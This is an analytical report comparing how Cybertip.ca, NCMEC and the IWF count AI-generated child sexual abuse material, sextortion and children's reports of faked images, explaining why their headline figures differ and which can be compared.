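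### Where the reports come from

Cybertip.ca gets most of its reports from the public, while NCMEC gets most of its reports from companies, which US law requires to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent 21,181,300 reports that year and the public sent 170,193, less than 1% of the total. Five companies accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. Because these companies have users around the world, 77% of the reports concerned people outside the United States, presumably including some Canadians.

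NCMEC received six times as many public reports as Cybertip.ca, but the United States has about eight times Canada's population. Cybertip.ca may even hear from more victims. Victims sent 26% of its reports in 2025, or about 7,300, while NCMEC received just over 5,700 directly from victims. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a separate service for people who want sexual images of themselves as minors removed. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, and some of the young people who used it might otherwise have reported to the CyberTipline.

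The IWF takes reports from the public and also searches for material itself, which few hotlines have permission to do, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Its "reports" are usually webpages that an analyst has found to contain illegal images. Cybertip.ca's 28,116 reports are messages it received, some of which may not involve anything illegal. That total excludes what Project Arachnid finds.

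### The IWF's counts

The IWF's first study of AI images, in October 2023, covered a single dark web forum over one month. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them criminal. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough to be treated as photographs under UK law. The 20,254 total is almost seven times the number judged criminal, so quoting it as the number of AI abuse images overstates the finding.

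That study is separate from the IWF's annual series, which covers the pages its analysts act on in their ordinary work. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, and those for 2025 come from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

| Realistic AI material | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 42 | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | not given | 7,063 | 8,029 |
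| Videos alone | not given | 13 | 3,443 |
| Average items per report | not given | 37 | 16 |

An AI image is legally "realistic" if people cannot distinguish it from a photograph, and UK law treats it as one under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The IWF adds realistic images to the lists that companies use to block pages and recognise copies. Cartoons, drawings and obviously computer-generated pictures fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, and the IWF keeps a separate list of them. Both kinds are illegal, but the headline figure of 8,029 excludes 82 non-realistic items.

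The test is whether an image looks realistic, regardless of whether the child shown exists. Canadian law does not make this distinction between photographs and drawings, so C3P's figure of 9,000 AI images for 2024 may include some that the IWF would have left out of its headline figure.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) states that reports rose by 154% in 2025, while the number of realistic images and videos rose by only 14%. The IWF does not appear to have explained the gap, but the table largely does. Analysts found many more pages, but the average page had less than half as much material. A few pages with very large collections could have inflated the 2024 total.

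If all 13 videos from 2024 were realistic, the number of still images fell 35%, from 7,050 to 4,586. The 14% rise therefore combines a huge increase in videos with a fall in stills, and each video counts as one item regardless of its length.

IWF analysts think that people who make this material moved from stills to video as new video models became available, although the IWF does not record this. The IWF may also have recorded some of the missing stills as photographs, because its analysts mark an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (the information stored with a file) suggests it.

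The IWF's count rose again in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in those six months, 40% more than the 4,512 it gave for the whole of 2025. The IWF's data page gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the increase 38%. The new count covers only still images, according to *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026). At the same pace, the IWF would find about 12,600 in the full year, well above the 2024 level.

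AI material remains a small part of what the IWF handles. It made up 1% of the criminal images in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and about 5% of the videos (3,443 of 63,682), according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

### What NCMEC's 1.5 million reports contain

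NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It counts any report in which AI played some part, including sexual conversations with chatbots and real photographs that a company found while checking its training data. The figures therefore don't show a 300-fold increase in AI-generated abuse images, although many people have read them that way.

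NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports as follows. All the figures are rounded, most of them down.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| A user uploading a file and giving text prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
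| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Some link with AI, but too little detail to classify | 133,000 |

These add up to about 1.43 million, and NCMEC does not account for the remaining 70,000 or so.

Amazon's reports came from software that compared the company's training data with a database of known abuse images. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, reports a spokesperson's statement that none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set the software to accept loose matches, and people who later reviewed the 1,098,047 items found that 99.6% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

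Without the retracted reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure of 67,000. That comparison is uncertain because Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon filed 30,759 reports through its AI account that year, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. If the 67,000 includes all of those, reports from outside Amazon grew about ninefold or more.

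Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, traced the confusion to a single box marked "Generative AI" on the CyberTipline form. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking the box means that a file probably contains AI-generated content, but companies tick it for many other reasons. In the first half of 2025 they ticked it about 485,000 times. Amazon accounted for 380,000 of those reports and OpenAI for 75,000, so the national figure depended heavily on how these two companies used the box.

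Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), only partly supports this. About 7,000 reports concerned users who had generated or possessed such material, but another 175,000 concerned people who tried to generate it or put abuse files into AI tools. NCMEC combines these groups into a total of 182,000, which is the better figure for AI misuse by individuals. It still counts reports of what people did or attempted, and some attempts may have produced nothing.

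### Children who report fakes of themselves

The closest British equivalent to Cybertip.ca's NCDII series comes from Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. Under-18s use it to report sexual images of themselves that are online or might end up there. Since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake.

According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 included at least one image that the child believed someone had faked. Analysts judged that the images met the legal threshold for CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. They confirmed that these images were illegal, but the claim that an image was fake came from the child.

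Cybertip.ca recorded 19 AI cases among children's NCDII reports in 2025, about one for every 21 British reports. Britain has less than twice Canada's population, so population alone does not explain the difference. Report Remove is designed to get images taken down, and children can report an image before anyone has shared it, whereas an NCDII case normally begins with sharing. The British option also covers all digital editing, including editing done without AI. Children may also know more about Report Remove because Childline helps to run it.

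The 21-to-1 ratio therefore cannot show that British children are more likely to be victims. The trends are more useful. Both services have received more such reports, though the British increase may partly reflect children getting used to a new question. The British numbers are too large for one incident at one school to explain the rise.

### Realism

The IWF has said much more than C3P about telling AI images from photographs. Its analysts used to look for a polished, airbrushed appearance, but in 2025 they found this no longer worked because many AI images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. They knew some images were synthetic only because they recognised the child and knew the scene had never happened, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

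This way of detecting fakes is troubling because it works only for children whose abuse images analysts already know. The IWF accepts that it has probably recorded some AI images as photographs, so its counts of AI images are likely too low, and the error may grow as the images improve.

NCMEC's experience suggests that companies miss even more. From 2023 to 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while submitting companies labelled just over 11,000. Some companies may have recognised AI images without labelling them. NCMEC gives no error rate for its own staff, so the 158,000 figure could be too high or too low.

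### Real victims in AI images

All three organisations report that people use AI to make new images of real children. IWF analysts have found models trained on the likenesses of survivors whose abuse images have circulated for years. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. NCMEC says it has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

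None of the three organizations appears to have published the share of its AI images that show a known child. The 275 are identified victims, a much smaller group than the children depicted.

The IWF relies partly on C3P's work to describe the effect on survivors. It cites a 2017 C3P survey in which nearly 70% of survivors feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates AI image generators, so although it supports claims about how circulating images affect people, it cannot show whether synthetic versions add to the harm.

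In January 2026 the IWF also said its analysts had found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum, and that users there appeared to have made them with Grok. The discovery mattered because Grok is a mainstream product with millions of users, but the IWF gave no figures on how often this happened.

### Sextortion

Sextortion reports to C3P have fallen since 2023, to an average of six a day, while reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC rose 37% in 2025, to 137 a day. In Britain, sextortion reports to Report Remove had passed the 2025 total by the middle of 2026, and 95% involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

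A change in US law explains some of this. Since 2024, the REPORT Act has required companies to report online enticement, the category in which NCMEC places sextortion, so NCMEC's numbers would have risen even if offending had not. No similar change explains the British increase, which is harder to reconcile with the Canadian decline.

NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail. This matches C3P's warning of October 2026. In its 2025 review, however, the IWF described AI extortion mainly as something its analysts feared. None of the three has published the proportion of sextortion cases that involve AI, so it is unclear whether AI is driving the increases in cases in Britain and the United States.

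### The work of sorting reports

In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline, based on interviews with police, company staff and others. It found that officers had far more reports than they could investigate and struggled to tell which ones might lead to a child in danger. Companies often left important details out of their reports, and NCMEC had been slow to improve its technology. Court rulings also limited when NCMEC staff could open a file that nobody at the company had viewed. The researchers warned that realistic AI images would make these problems worse.

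Amazon's reports the following year caused much the same trouble, though they contained no AI-generated images. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they included neither the file nor its hash, and Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nobody could do anything with them. NCMEC named twelve companies, including Amazon's AI service and Grok's owner X.AI, for which more than half of reports in 2025 did not show where the offence took place. It said both had improved by early 2026.

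NCMEC uses hash matching too. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, but staff still labelled 14.6 million files that year. NCMEC has not said how much staff time new AI images take.

In the IWF's 2023 study, twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the 11,108 images, or about 28 seconds on each. Hotline analysts today probably need longer, because those in the study already knew that the images were AI-generated and did not have to work out whether a child needed rescuing.

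### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Figure | Unit | Period | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybertip.ca | 2,678 | Probably images and videos | June 2023 to March 2024 | Sexual deepfakes of youth |
| Cybertip.ca | 9,000 | Images and videos | 2024 | Sexually explicit AI images of children and youth |
| Cybertip.ca | 19 | Reports from children | 2025 | NCDII cases involving AI |
| IWF | 7,644 | Images and videos | 2024 | Criminal AI material, realistic or not |
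| IWF | 491 | Reports, usually webpages | 2025 | Contains realistic AI-generated CSAM |
| IWF | 8,029 | Images and videos | 2025 | Realistic AI-generated CSAM |
| Pandey, on the IWF | 6,310 | Still images | January to June 2026 | AI-generated CSAM |
| IWF | 397 | Reports from children | 2025 | Child believes an image is fake |
| NCMEC | 1.5 million | Reports | 2025 | Any link with generative AI, including reports that Amazon retracted |
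| NCMEC | 182,000 | Reports | 2025 | User possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM |
| NCMEC | 158,000 | Images and videos | 2023 to 2025 | Staff labelled the file as AI-generated |

The IWF's annual figures are the best evidence of change over time because its definition of realistic material stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, though they still depend on where its analysts searched. NCMEC's totals for 2024 and 2025 are comparable only if both exclude training-data reports.

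The closest comparison between countries is of AI images and videos in 2024, when Cybertip.ca processed 9,000 and the IWF found 7,644. The totals are similar, so the small Canadian tipline seems to handle about as much AI material as one of the world's best-known hotlines. The comparison is rough because there are doubts about what C3P's 9,000 includes. It is also weak evidence about either country, since both organisations handle material from around the world. The two figures cannot be added together, because the same image may have reached both organisations.
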